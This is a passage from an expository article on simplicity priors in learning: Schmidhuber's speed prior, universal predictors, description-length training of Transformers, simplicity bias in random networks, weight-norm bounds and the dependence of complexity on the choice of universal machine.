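Duersch and Catanach try to correct for this in their decision trees by weighting each sampled tree in proportion to its posterior probability divided by the probability that the algorithm would propose it. They also ignore the labels when choosing the first two levels of splits, which makes the sample more varied. But weighting cannot account for a tree that is never sampled. Suppose one tree has 20% of the posterior probability and the algorithm proposes it once in 10,000 attempts. An ensemble of 1,000 trees will miss it about 90% of the time. If it does appear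 once, it will receive about 71% of the total weight.

### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, is computable because it gives less weight to slow programs. It comes from a search that runs in phases. In phase i, each program of length l, up to i bits, gets 2^(i−l) steps, so shorter programs run for longer. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

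S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−2|p|)/t(p, x).

The sum runs over programs p that print x, and t(p, x) is the number of steps they take. Filan and colleagues propose a variant that counts the length only once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x).

Under this variant, doubling a program's running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. All the strings that take more than t steps to compute have a combined probability of at most 1/t.

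The time penalty is mild. For the parity table, the rule would have to run about 2^888 times as long as the 1,000-bit lookup table before the two had equal weight. The penalty also doesn't make pseudorandom labels count as noise, as epiplexity does, because a program that already contains the right seed runs quickly.

Filan and colleagues prove that S_Kt predicts well if some program can estimate the source's probabilities in polynomial time. Let L be the expected loss, over n steps, of a predictor that knows the source. The extra loss of a predictor based on S_Kt is at most

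2D + 2√(LD),

where D grows no faster than log n. On a deterministic sequence L is zero, so the number of errors grows at most logarithmically. The speed prior thus gives up the guarantee for slow sources, and even for fast ones its error bound keeps growing, while the bound for the Solomonoff prior does not.

The logarithmic bound for Schmidhuber's original prior, S_Fast, is proved only for deterministic sequences. Whether S_Fast also predicts random sequences well was left open. Random sequences are difficult because a program that prints one has to contain its random bits, and S_Fast penalises each of those bits twice.

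S_Fast and S_Kt are computable but impractical. The known algorithms take time exponential in the length of the string for S_Fast, and doubly exponential for S_Kt. No polynomial-time program can approximate either prior to a fixed relative accuracy. If one could, the sequence that always does the opposite of what the prior predicts would also take only polynomial time to compute. The prior would then have to predict that sequence well, which contradicts its being wrong at every step.

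Computing S_Fast for a sequence takes only polynomial time if the sequence can be computed in polynomial time. But the running time in the proof of this includes a factor of about 2^(2|p|), where p is a program for the sequence and |p| is its length in bits. For a 112-bit program, the factor is more than 10^67. An earlier method by Vladimir Vovk runs in polynomial time, but the user must fix in advance how long the sources may take to compute.

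Duersch and Catanach suggest a stricter measure of program complexity, which would count every symbol a program writes or moves between fast and slow memory. This would rule out the search program in the uncomputability proof, which is short but has to write out an enormous number of strings. They leave the details to future work.

### Restricted interpreters

The interpreters in *Parsimonious Inference* avoid the halting problem because every valid polynomial or decision tree produces its predictions in a known number of steps. The search can still be large, since 31 possible values for each of 21 coefficients give about 2^104 polynomials. The sampler therefore changes only two coefficients at a time, the leading one and one other, and compares all 961 combinations of their values.

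The restriction sacrifices any rule that the interpreter cannot express briefly. A decision tree can compute the parity of ten digits only by testing all ten on every path, which takes 1,023 branches and 1,024 leaves. In Duersch and Catanach's code this tree takes about 7,490 bits, but the labels in the table offer at most 1,000 bits of prediction information, so the best tree is a single leaf that predicts each label with a probability of about one half. Under an interpreter limited to trees, the parity table would therefore be modelled as coin tosses, and a tree that computes parity perfectly would count as memorisation.

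### Networks trained on random programs

Another substitute is a neural network trained to imitate the prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs and trained networks to predict their outputs one symbol at a time. This is a form of meta-learning, in which a network learns from many tasks how to learn a new one. The predictor with the lowest average loss is the Bayesian mixture over the programs that generate the data. With unlimited data, a large enough network and perfect training, the network would therefore make the same predictions as the mixture.

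Three infinities stand in the way of using the full prior: there are infinitely many programs, some run forever, and outputs can be endless. Grau-Moya and colleagues limited programs to L bits, s steps and n output symbols, which gives the computable prior

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

over the programs p within those limits whose output begins with x. It approaches the Solomonoff prior from below as the limits rise.

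In the experiments, the researchers ran programs in a seven-instruction language for up to 1,000 steps, with up to 256 symbols of output. Because most random programs are uninteresting, they changed the sampling probabilities, which made "interesting" programs 137 times as common. They proved that such a change preserves universality if every program prefix keeps a positive, computable probability and these probabilities approach zero as the prefixes get longer.

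Larger networks made better predictions. All of them had a lower loss than an upper bound on the Solomonoff prior's loss, computed from a shortened version of the program that had generated each sequence. The bound is loose, so this does not show how close the networks came to the prior. A cleaner test used random sources for which the exact Bayesian predictor can be computed. The largest Transformer matched that predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, the training length, but Transformers did badly on sequences of 1,024. Transformers trained on random programs also became slightly more accurate on a separate set of algorithmic tasks.

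Training used 500,000 steps of 128 sequences each, for a total of 64 million (about 2^26) sequences. A program with a sampling probability far below 2^(−26) probably never appeared, so the network can predict its output well only by generalising from other programs.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* analyses what happens when such a network is only nearly optimal. Suppose its predictions diverge from those of the ideal mixture by η bits in total. For a source with prior weight w, the additional squared error can be as large as a constant times η/w. The average additional error over all sources, weighted by their prior weights, is at most a constant times η.

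The proof of the worst case changes a predictor only after an opening to which the mixture gives low probability. Suppose the mixture gives an opening a probability of 2^(−20), and a deterministic source always starts with it. If the next 1,048 predictions after that opening are replaced with probabilities of 1/2, each replacement adds at most 2^(−20) bits to the divergence, so the total added is at most about 0.001 bits. But because the source always starts with that opening, it always encounters the replaced predictions, and their squared errors sum to 262. If the source has a complexity of 20 bits, the exact mixture's squared errors would sum to at most about 7.

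A network with a low average loss can therefore still be unreliable for judging whether a particular dataset has a short rule. It may give a long code to data generated by a rare rule, making the data look like noise. Training can reduce this risk for chosen kinds of data. If 1% of the training sequences come from an important family of sources, the average additional error on that family is at most a constant plus a multiple of 100η, however rare the family was before.

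*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* describes an ideal form of meta-learning that would learn the universal prior, but this ideal cannot be computed either.

### A description-length objective for Transformers

Shaw and colleagues take a different route. They keep the ordinary setting, in which a network learns from one dataset, and ask for a code over its weights that becomes universal as the network grows. For a network of a given size R, let K_R(f) be the length of the shortest program that computes the function f within corresponding limits on time and memory. A family of two-part codes is asymptotically optimal if there is a constant c such that, for every size and every dataset,

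L_R(Y | X) ≤ min_f [K_R(f) + log(1/p_f(Y | X))] + c.

Here L_R(Y | X) is the shortest total code for the labels Y given the inputs X, and p_f(Y | X) is the probability f assigns to those labels. As the limits rise, the right-hand side falls to the best two-part code that any program could provide, up to a constant.

The proof that such codes exist uses a compiler that turns symbolic programs into Transformer weights. The compiled network simulates a Turing machine. More layers allow more steps, and a longer context provides more memory. Adjustable tokens in front of the input hold the program. If the program takes l bits, the prior assigns the matching weights a probability of 2^(−l), however many parameters the network has. This prior is in effect a code for programs, and it provides no gradient for gradient descent to follow because it assigns all other weights a probability of zero.

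The variational version replaces the discrete code with smooth distributions. Each weight has a posterior, and groups of weights share a learned mixture of Gaussians as their prior. Training minimises the variational code length.

Repeated values take few bits under a prior with several narrow peaks. Suppose the prior has two equal peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.01. A weight whose posterior matches one of the peaks takes 1 bit. The same posterior takes 6.64 bits under a single bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

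Shaw and colleagues prove that this version can also be asymptotically optimal. The proof uses the same weights in every layer, so extra layers do not lengthen the description. It also shares each prior across the program tokens, so the number of settings in the prior does not grow with memory. If each layer has its own weights, and each weight takes a fixed number of bits, the bound grows with the size of the network instead of the length of the program.

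### What ordinary training found

The experiment used parity again. The training set had 100,000 strings of 1 to 20 binary digits, and the test strings had 21 to 40. Shaw and colleagues trained 42-layer Transformers from random weights and also compiled a solution by hand. The compiled solution moves through the string one position per layer and flips a stored bit at each 1.

| Starting weights | Training | Bits for the model | Bits for the labels | Accuracy on longer strings |
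|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational, Adam | 2,810,000 | 236 | 60.4% |
| Random | Variational, plain stochastic gradient descent | 2,440,000 | 158,000 | 49.6% |
| Compiled by hand | Variational | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Without a model, the labels take about 100,000 bits. The hand-built network reduces this to 870 bits. The network that Adam found predicts the training labels almost perfectly, but its total code is 28 times as long as the labels and over 3,000 times as long as the code for the hand-built network. The objective strongly favours the hand-built network, which generalises, but neither optimiser reached it from random weights.

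A smaller experiment suggests one possible cause. The task was to copy four binary digits with a two-layer network. A hand-built solution took 98.7 bits, and the best network trained from random weights took 337. The shared prior had several narrow peaks in the hand-built solution, but in the trained network it had collapsed into one broad peak, so precise weights took many bits to encode. Shaw and colleagues suggest looking for training methods that prevent the collapse, or for other codes. Duersch's 2023 work on sparse networks encountered a similar gap between the networks that are preferable in theory and those that gradient descent can find.

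Both tasks are tiny, and the researchers knew the answers in advance, so they could blame the search rather than the objective. On a task without a known short solution, a long code could mean either that the data have no simple rule or that training failed to find it.

The objective is also poorly suited to measuring networks trained by other methods. Many different weight settings compute the same function, and universality requires only one of them to have a short code, so the others may have very long ones. Shaw and colleagues therefore warn that such a code may not help in choosing among models that were not trained with this objective. For example, an ordinary network could compute parity on strings of every length it can read and still have a code millions of bits long.

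## Whether neural networks already favour short descriptions

Ordinary training might favour short descriptions without anyone computing them. If many more weight settings produce simple functions than complex ones, a network that starts from random weights and stops once it fits the data will probably reach a simple function. Weight decay could strengthen this tendency if simple functions need smaller weights.

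### Functions from random weights

Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested the first possibility in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), which *Nature Communications* published in 2025 with the title reworded as a statement. They studied functions that turn seven binary digits into one. Seven digits give 128 inputs and 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers took a network with ten layers of 40 units, which can express any of these functions, drew its weights at random 100 million times, and recorded the function each draw produced. The prior probability P(f) is the chance that random weights produce the function f.

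To estimate the complexity of f, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which gives low values to strings that repeat themselves. Earlier work on this system had found that P(f) stays below roughly

2^(−a K̃(f) + b),

where K̃(f) is the estimated complexity and a and b are constants. With a = 1, the bound falls as fast as the Solomonoff prior does with program length.

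An upper bound of this kind is expected from the coding theorem. If a computable random process produces f with probability 2^(−20), then f has a description of about 20 bits plus the bits needed to describe the process. Any function that is produced often must therefore be simple, but the converse need not hold. For example, choosing each of the 128 outputs by a coin toss would give every function the same probability, 2^(−128). The more informative finding is that random networks give the simplest functions a far higher probability than this.

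Earlier studies could not change the strength of the bias towards simple functions much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their good predictions. Mingard and colleagues were able to vary the bias by using the S-shaped activation function tanh. Raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 moves a tanh network from an ordered regime to a chaotic one, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This weakens the bias. With ReLU, another common activation function, the bias barely changes.

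They then trained both kinds of tanh network on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training labels, and picking one of them uniformly at random predicts the remaining labels no better than chance. The ordered network predicted simple target functions much better than the chaotic one, but both did badly on very complex targets. Across 1,000 random starts, the ordered network typically found functions simpler than the target, and the chaotic network found more complex ones.

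The chaotic network still had a strong bias. The researchers estimated that it gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. This was not enough because the number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. The ordered network's results were close to this. A modestly weaker bias can let complex functions dominate. If the probability instead falls as 2^(−0.8K), functions of 100 bits are together 2^16, or about 65,000, times as likely as functions of 20 bits.

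In another experiment, with 100 training examples, the researchers rejected every function above a chosen complexity. Once the limit was high enough to allow the target function, raising it further hardly affected the ordered network, but the uniform learner's error grew in proportion to the limit. Being able to represent complicated functions therefore does little harm to a learner with a strong enough bias towards simple ones.

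### Predicting what training finds

Mingard and colleagues also used the prior to predict the results of stochastic gradient descent. If a learner must fit every training label, the Bayesian posterior is the prior restricted to the functions that do so and rescaled. They approximated it by multiplying the prior probability of each level of complexity by

(1 − ε)^m,

where m is the number of training examples and ε is the error rate of a function at that level. This is roughly the chance that such a function fits m random examples. They averaged it over the five most accurate functions found at each level. A function that is wrong on an eighth of the inputs has a 12% chance of fitting 16 examples and a 1.4% chance of fitting 32, so more data concentrate the posterior near the complexity of the target.

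The predictions matched the main trends in the complexity of the learned functions, for both networks and for training sets of different sizes. This is good evidence that the prior matters, because the comparison varied the strength of the prior but not the architecture.

These results are weaker evidence for a preference based on Kolmogorov complexity in particular. A Lempel–Ziv measure would treat the binary digits of π as noise, even though a short program can generate them. The functions are also only 128 bits long, while Kolmogorov expected complexity values to differ by hundreds of bits even between reasonable languages. Kolmogorov complexity therefore hardly constrains which functions count as simple, so the results support a bias towards repetitive outputs more directly than a bias towards short programs.

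### The smallest weights that compute a function

Weight decay may have a more direct link to program length. Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for one class of networks, the smallest weights that can compute a function depend on the function's Kolmogorov complexity.

The networks are looped Transformers, which apply the same block of layers again and again. Their context grows by one position at each step, so it can serve as the tape of a Turing machine. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed number δ and lies within a fixed range. Let ‖θ‖ₚᵖ be the sum of the absolute weights, each raised to the power p, where p is at least 1. With p = 2, this is the sum of squares that weight decay penalises. Musat's theorem states that

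min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f).

The minimum is over networks of every size that compute f, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches one as K(f) grows. A weight of size δ contributes 1 to the left-hand side, so for networks that attain the minimum, this side is roughly the number of non-zero weights.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. If a network has k non-zero weights, removing every unit whose incoming weights are all zero leaves at most about k units. The program lists how many non-zero weights each row of each weight matrix contains, which takes a number of bits proportional to k. It then gives the column of each weight, which takes log₂ k bits per weight. The weights' values add only a constant number of bits per unit of norm. The total is about k log₂ k bits, which must be at least K(f), up to a constant for the program that simulates the network.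 So k must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

The other half turns a program into a network. Let n be the length of the shortest program for f. Musat stores the program in the positions of k weights of size δ within a matrix of b rows and b columns, where all other entries are zero. The number of possible arrangements is at least (b²/k)^k, so k weights are enough if

k log₂(b²/k) ≥ n.

Choosing b = n/(log₂ n)² makes k approach n/log₂ n. A small circuit of about 11b weights reads the matrix one entry at a time and writes the result into the context. A fixed set of other weights then decodes the program and runs it on a simulated universal machine. The circuit's share of the weights becomes negligible as n grows.

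The logarithm therefore comes from the positions of the weights, because a weight's position among many zeros can hold log₂ n bits, while its value holds only a few.

### Storing a million random bits

Suppose a network has to print 2^20 random bits, a little over a million. The leading term of the theorem gives 2^20/20, or about 52,000 non-zero weights. The construction in the proof needs far more. Its matrix has 2,622 rows and columns, and its formula

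k = n / log₂(b²/n)

gives about 387,000 non-zero weights, or up to 415,000 with the reader.

The proof counts the possible matrices only roughly. Counting them exactly and choosing a better matrix size reduces the total to about 168,000, which is still more than three times the leading term. With the proof's own choices, k comes within a factor of two of the leading term only when n reaches about 2^44 bits, or two terabytes, so networks of practical size may be far from the limit the theorem describes.

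The construction's capacity per weight depends on whether zeros are counted. Each of its 387,000 nonzero weights holds about 2.7 bits, but the matrix has nearly seven million entries, so it stores only about 0.15 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits is an average over all parameters, including any zeros, whereas zeros add nothing to the norm.

Like description length, the required norm grows with the number of rows for a network that memorises random labels, but not for one that computes parity.

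### From the smallest norm to actual training

The norm rises more slowly than program length. Its leading term is about 100 for a program of 1,000 bits and about 50,000 for a program of a million bits. Musat compensates by choosing the strength of the penalty to suit the task. If the best two-part code for the data has a total length of C bits, the penalty per unit of norm should be about δ^(−p) log₂ C. With this penalty, the network that minimises the penalised loss has a two-part code whose length divided by C approaches one as the task becomes more complex. Nobody knows C in advance, but the penalty requires only a rough estimate of its logarithm.

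This guarantee concerns total code length. For the noisy parity table, that total was the same whether or not the model listed the exceptions, so a network could satisfy such a guarantee and still store a lot of noise.

Musat also derives a bound on test error that depends on the norm instead of the number of parameters. For a network that fits n training examples and has k non-zero weights of size δ, the leading term is about k log₂ k divided by n. With 1,000 such weights and 100,000 examples, this is about 10%. The full bound is weaker by an unknown amount, because it has another term that grows with the norm and Musat does not evaluate that term's constant.

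A more basic limitation is that the results describe global optima and leave out how training reaches them. No algorithm can find the minimum norm for every function, because its answers would give lower bounds on Kolmogorov complexity that grow without limit, and no program can compute such bounds. Weight decay only moves the incomputability of Kolmogorov complexity into the search for the best weights.

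Musat's results for random weights are less encouraging. They concern increasingly large looped networks whose weights are all drawn independently from the same distribution, which may change with the network's size. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with any given small norm approaches zero. If that expected number approaches a finite limit, almost every network prints nothing on any input.

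The second result holds because a network can print only if at least one coordinate of its internal state has both a non-zero incoming weight and a non-zero weight leading to the output. The probability that a network meets this condition or the corresponding one for halting is at most about 2μ²/d, where d is the total number of weights and μ is the expected number of non-zero weights. If μ is 100, this bound is 2% for a network with a million weights and 0.02% for one with 100 million.

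The minimum norm also can't be turned directly into a prior by giving each function a weight that falls exponentially with it. These weights sum to infinity, because the number of functions grows exponentially with K while their weights fall only exponentially in K/log K. Musat leaves open whether distributions with ever more non-zero weights might still give a useful prior over programs.

### Bushnaq's bound for Bayesian networks

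A different argument also starts from the volume of weight space, as Mingard and colleagues' experiments did. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) connects singular learning theory, which the learning coefficient comes from, to algorithmic information theory, which includes Solomonoff induction.

The learner starts with a uniform prior over all weight settings in a finite box and updates it exactly by Bayes' theorem. It predicts N binary labels in turn, seeing each input before its label. Choose any weight setting w* and any tolerance ε. Let V be the fraction of the box in which a network's log-probabilities, in bits, stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input. Then

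expected code length of the labels ≤ log₂(1/V) + Nε + expected code length under w*.

The left-hand side is the length of a prequential code. The proof resembles the one for Solomonoff's error bound. The learner's mixture gives the acceptable region weight V, and every network in that region gives each label at least 2^(−ε) times the probability w* gives it. The mixture therefore gives all N labels together at least V × 2^(−Nε) times the probability w* gives them. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

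The best tolerance depends on the amount of data. Suppose specifying the region takes 1,000 bits at ε = 0.01 and 1,150 bits at ε = 0.001. With 10,000 labels, the finer tolerance saves only 90 bits in the second term, less than the 150 bits it adds to the first. With 100,000 labels, it saves 900 bits, so the total description is shorter.

Bushnaq assumes that a probabilistic program generates each label from its own input, but places no condition on how the inputs arise, so they may change completely halfway through the data. Results in singular learning theory usually require independent inputs from a fixed source, and they measure the average error on that source. Without this assumption, the networks in the acceptable region must agree with w* on every input the learner might receive, so the region can be much smaller and the bound correspondingly weaker.

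The bound applies to any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, so it does not by itself connect neural networks to short programs. The connection requires simple programs to occupy large volumes of weight space. The first of Bushnaq's two conjectures about this is that a learner using resource-limited programs would predict nearly as well as the network, apart from a penalty for describing the network's architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate a network.

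The second conjecture is that the network would predict nearly as well as any resource-limited program, apart from the overhead of simulating a universal machine in the weights. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures. A solution with a short program could take up very little of the weight space, and the network might then need far more data than a Solomonoff-style learner.

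The proof has been difficult even for networks that can simulate a universal machine. In *Proof idea*, a sketch from February 2025, Bushnaq proposed using some layers of a Transformer to simulate the machine and others to store its program. A shorter program leaves more storage weights free to vary, so it should occupy more volume. But the free weights must not disturb the calculation whatever values they take, and ensuring this increases the error bound. In the version Bushnaq gave in the comments, each program bit counts as f(4.5 + 2.5d) bits in the bound, where f is the number of bits per weight and d is the width of the network's internal state. With 16-bit weights and a width of 1,000, the 112-bit parity rule would count as about 4.5 million bits. Bushnaq hoped to reduce the factor in brackets to one, but had no proof that this was possible.

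A commenter on *Proof idea* objected more generally that a Bayesian error bound holds for any prior that gives the true source some probability, so it involves Kolmogorov complexity only if someone has built that into the prior. For continuous weights, the prior affects only a term that stays constant as the data grow, while the term with the learning coefficient keeps growing. Bushnaq replied that a uniform prior over the weights already favours short programs, because every unused program bit leaves weights free. The later discussion led to an upper bound on the learning coefficient, equal to the program length times a constant plus an allowance for the simulated machine. The coefficient may be much smaller, since a network can often solve a problem without simulating a general-purpose computer.

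### Networks of fixed size and running time

A related dispute arose in the comments on Belrose and Pope (2024), *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay about deceptive AI. One commenter argued that results about Solomonoff induction do not apply to deep learning, because it adjusts the parameters of a single circuit of fixed structure, size and running time rather than searching over programs or circuits of different lengths. Another replied that one can easily restrict the theory to algorithms of a fixed size, and the first asked for an example.

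Bushnaq's later post explains how a prior over programs of fixed size can strongly favour short descriptions. Suppose all programs have exactly T bits and equal prior probability. If a rule needs only the first l bits, the other T − l bits can take any values, so 2^(T−l) of the 2^T programs implement it. Their total probability is 2^(−l), just as in the Solomonoff prior. With T = 1,000, the 112-bit parity rule has 2^888 versions. The same preference can arise in a neural network of fixed size, provided that unused parameters leave the function unchanged.

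Fixed running time is a more serious restriction. Bushnaq's resource-limited learner competes only with programs that run within given limits on time and memory, so a short rule that takes too long to run may have no equivalent in the network. Even for fast rules, program length may not be the relevant measure. *Proof idea* suggests that in networks without a loop, the learning coefficient is more closely related to circuit size than to program length. Musat similarly cites a 2025 result by Jacot that bounds the weight norm of such networks above and below in terms of the size of the smallest binary circuit.

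Circuit size and program length can differ greatly. A program for parity has the same length whether the input has ten digits or a million, but a circuit needs about one exclusive-or gate per digit. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks*, by Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne, studies how many training examples a learner could save by minimising description length over polynomial-time Turing machines instead of Boolean circuits. The paper uses the circuits to represent neural networks.

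The objection is weaker when a network can reuse its own output. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back can run for longer on harder problems. Musat cites proofs that this makes Transformers Turing-complete, even with constant-precision weights. The proofs show which programs such a model can express, but not how much of the weight space each program occupies.

### Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling

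Even if short programs took up far more of weight space than long ones, training might not find them proportionally more often. Gradient descent moves from one starting point in small steps, each of which reduces the loss on some of the data, rather than sampling from the whole space. It can therefore miss a large region of good solutions if no path of such steps leads there.

*Proof idea* cites parity learning as a task where Bayesian learning succeeds and gradient descent fails. Suppose each label is the parity of an unknown subset of 100 input digits. There are 2^100 possible subsets, and each random example rules out about half of those that remain. After 110 examples, the chance that any wrong subset still fits is below one in a thousand, so a Bayesian learner that gives the subsets equal weight will almost certainly have found the right one. But every wrong subset gives the correct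 label on exactly half of all inputs, even if it differs from the true subset by a single digit, so a learner that improves its guess gradually cannot tell when it is close. Shaw and colleagues' Transformers failed to find the short parity solution when trained from random weights, which shows a similar gap between the best description and the one that training reaches.

Bushnaq accepts that training only approximates Bayesian learning, calling it a "cheap bargain bin" version. Bushnaq suggests that training might still inherit the preference for short descriptions because simple changes to a function correspond to many more changes in the weights than complicated ones do. A training step would then be more likely to make a simple change. *Proof idea* presents this as a story about training and tries to prove only the part about Bayesian learning.

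Experiments give this account some support. Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison across many datasets and architectures, in which gradient descent found each function with roughly the probability that the Bayesian posterior assigns to it. They report the same agreement for their seven-digit functions. These results are compatible with gradient descent failing on parity over 100 digits, where the right function is easy to describe but hard to approach gradually.

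The seven-digit comparison was also made when each network first fitted all its training labels. In DeMoss and colleagues' experiments, the networks were still memorising at that point, and the regularised ones generalised only much later. A prior over random initial weights might predict the first solution in such cases, but the later shift to generalising depends on how regularisation and continued training change networks that already fit the data.

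## The choice of language and the case for simplicity

Any claim that networks favour short descriptions assumes a language in which to measure the descriptions. The invariance theorem says that description lengths in two universal languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be larger than all the evidence in a dataset.

### A difference of 1,000 bits

Suppose translating a program between two languages, U and V, adds at most 1,000 bits in either direction. Some labels take 1,000 bits to encode with hypothesis A and 1,050 with hypothesis B, so the data favour A by 50 bits.

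| Language | Bits for A | Bits for B | Total with A | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 300 | 700 | 1,300 | 1,750 |
| V | 700 | 300 | 1,700 | 1,350 |

Both languages are consistent with the theorem, since neither hypothesis changes length by more than 400 bits between them. But the odds are 2^450 to 1 in favour of A under U, and 2^350 to 1 in favour of B under V. If A saves a tenth of a bit per label, the 50 bits come from 500 labels, and B stays ahead under V until there are 4,000. A difference of 400 bits is within the range Kolmogorov expected between reasonable languages, so a reversal like this can occur between two reasonable languages.

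Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that the order in which one chooses the machines and the sequence also matters. The difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero if one fixes two machines and lets a sequence grow, but it can be as large as one likes if one fixes the sequence first and then picks the machines.

*Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example of how the choice of machine can change a string's probability. It compares two universal machines on a string s of a million coin tosses. The first, U_nice, is a natural choice, and s almost certainly has no short program on it. The second, U_bad, prints s when its program is the single digit 0, and runs y on U_nice when its program is 1 followed by y. Every other program is only one bit longer on U_bad than on U_nice. Yet U_bad gives s a probability of at least one half, while U_nice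 gives it about 2^(−1,000,000).

The same construction works for a lookup table of 1,000 random labels. On a machine that prints the table when given the program 0, the table takes one bit. The coin hypothesis takes 21 bits plus 1,000 for the labels, so the table no longer has any excess complexity.

### A basis that contains the answer

Duersch and Catanach rigged a language in this way for polynomials. A polynomial is a weighted sum of basis functions, and the weights are its coefficients. They fitted the same data using several bases, with the same bell-curve prior on every coefficient. One basis was the Chebyshev polynomials, a standard choice. Another began with a polynomial that had already memorised the data, followed by the Chebyshev polynomials. The fitted curves depended heavily on the basis, and Bayesian inference did not remove the artefacts of memorisation.

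Under their code for coefficients, the rigged basis greatly shortens the description of the memorising curve. If one symbol gives the number of further digits in a coefficient, from none to four, each coefficient takes between 2.32 and 6.32 bits. A curve that needs all 21 Chebyshev coefficients at the finest precision then takes 133 bits, excluding the symbol for its degree. In the rigged basis, the memorising curve is the first basis function multiplied by 1, which takes 3.32 bits. It can then easily have the highest value of ω, and under Corollary 6 the best available model does not memorise, even though the curve and the data are unchanged.

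Duersch and Catanach call such interpreters "nefarious". They counter them by writing every interpreter in a common universal language and adding its length to that of the description. Defining the rigged function then takes about as many bits as it saves. A useful interpreter can still reduce the total length. One that takes 500 extra bits to define but saves 60 on each dataset does so from the ninth dataset onwards, whereas the rigged function helps with only one.

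But the common language is also a choice, and U_bad could be that language. Duersch and Catanach acknowledge that justifying the choice by a further language would lead to an infinite regress.

### A self-consistent prior over languages

Theorem 3 of *Parsimonious Inference* avoids the regress by using a finite set of universal languages to weight one another. A simulator is a piece of code that lets programs written for language i run on language j. Give each simulator a weight of 2^(−length), and let T(i | j) be the share of the total weight on language j that belongs to simulators of i. A prior over the languages is consistent if

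p(i) = Σ T(i | j) p(j),

where the sum runs over all languages j in the set. In words, if one draws a language from the prior and then draws a simulator at random on that language, the language one arrives at has the same distribution as the one drawn.

Universal languages can all simulate one another, so every T(i | j) is positive. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a square matrix of positive numbers has only one eigenvector, up to scale, whose entries are all positive. Each column of T sums to one, so its eigenvalue is 1, and rescaling the eigenvector so that its entries sum to one gives the only consistent prior.

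Müller's two machines show the effect. Considering only the shortest simulators, U_bad simulates U_nice with one bit and itself with none. The weights are 1/2 and 1, which become 1/3 and 2/3 after rescaling. On U_nice, a simulator of U_bad has to contain s and so takes about a million bits. Consistency requires

p(U_bad) × 1/3 = p(U_nice) × 2^(−1,000,000),

so U_bad receives a prior probability of only about 3 × 2^(−1,000,000). Averaged over both machines, the probability of s is 2.5 × 2^(−1,000,000). Including the rigged machine has shortened the code for s by 1.3 bits instead of a million.

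This protection depends on which machines are in the set. If all of them print s from the program 0, every weighted average gives s a probability of at least one half. Duersch and Catanach accept that the choice of which interpreters to compare remains subjective. They add that, without calculating the simulator lengths, one can only prefer interpreters that appear simple.

### Why the method fails for all computers

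Müller had tried a similar method on the set of all universal computers. Feeding a computer one random bit turns it into a computer that behaves like the original with that bit already read. Repeating this step gives a random walk from computer to computer, which avoids any bit that would lead to a computer that is not universal. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning fixed long-run shares of time spent at each computer, those shares would be natural weights.

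Müller proves that the random walk between universal computers has no stationary distribution. The proof builds an infinite chain of universal computers, M1, M2, M3 and so on. Each Mi reads i bits, turns into an ordinary universal computer if they are all zeros, and otherwise turns into the next computer in the chain. The chances of moving to the next computer are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and their product is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at M1 has at least a 28% chance of never returning. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus, because each computer mostly simulates slightly modified copies of itself.

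Theorem 3 is compatible with this result because a finite chain has to end. In a simplified version, the walk returns to M1 after an all-zero reading or when it reaches the end of the chain. M1 then has 25% of the stationary distribution with ten machines, and about 0.3% with 1,000. Every finite version has exactly one consistent distribution, but each machine's share shrinks towards zero as the chain grows. Adding more languages to a finite set therefore need not bring the weights closer to a final answer.

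Some infinite sets of computers do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, every computer resets to the same universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input, which keeps the walk from drifting away. But the choice of string and machine is arbitrary.

No such set is uniquely natural, by a symmetry argument. Take any computable one-to-one relabelling of the output strings, such as swapping 0s and 1s, and apply it to every computer in the set. The relabelled computers simulate one another exactly as before, so they keep the same weights, now attached to different strings. If the set already contains enough relabelled versions of its computers, each string must be as probable as infinitely many others, which is impossible unless they all have probability zero. If the set leaves some versions out, someone has to choose which ones to omit.

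Müller concludes that every other attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will also fail. The theorems cover only this random walk, but any method that assigns complexity to strings has to start from some encoding. In Müller's example, a description of a box of gas can list the particles' positions before their velocities or the other way round.

### Simplicity relative to existing information

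Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give up the search for an absolute measure. They consider a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, observed at three points: f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. There are 19^16 functions that fit. One is f(x) = x, which predicts f(0) = 0. Another is

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19,

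which predicts f(0) = 9.

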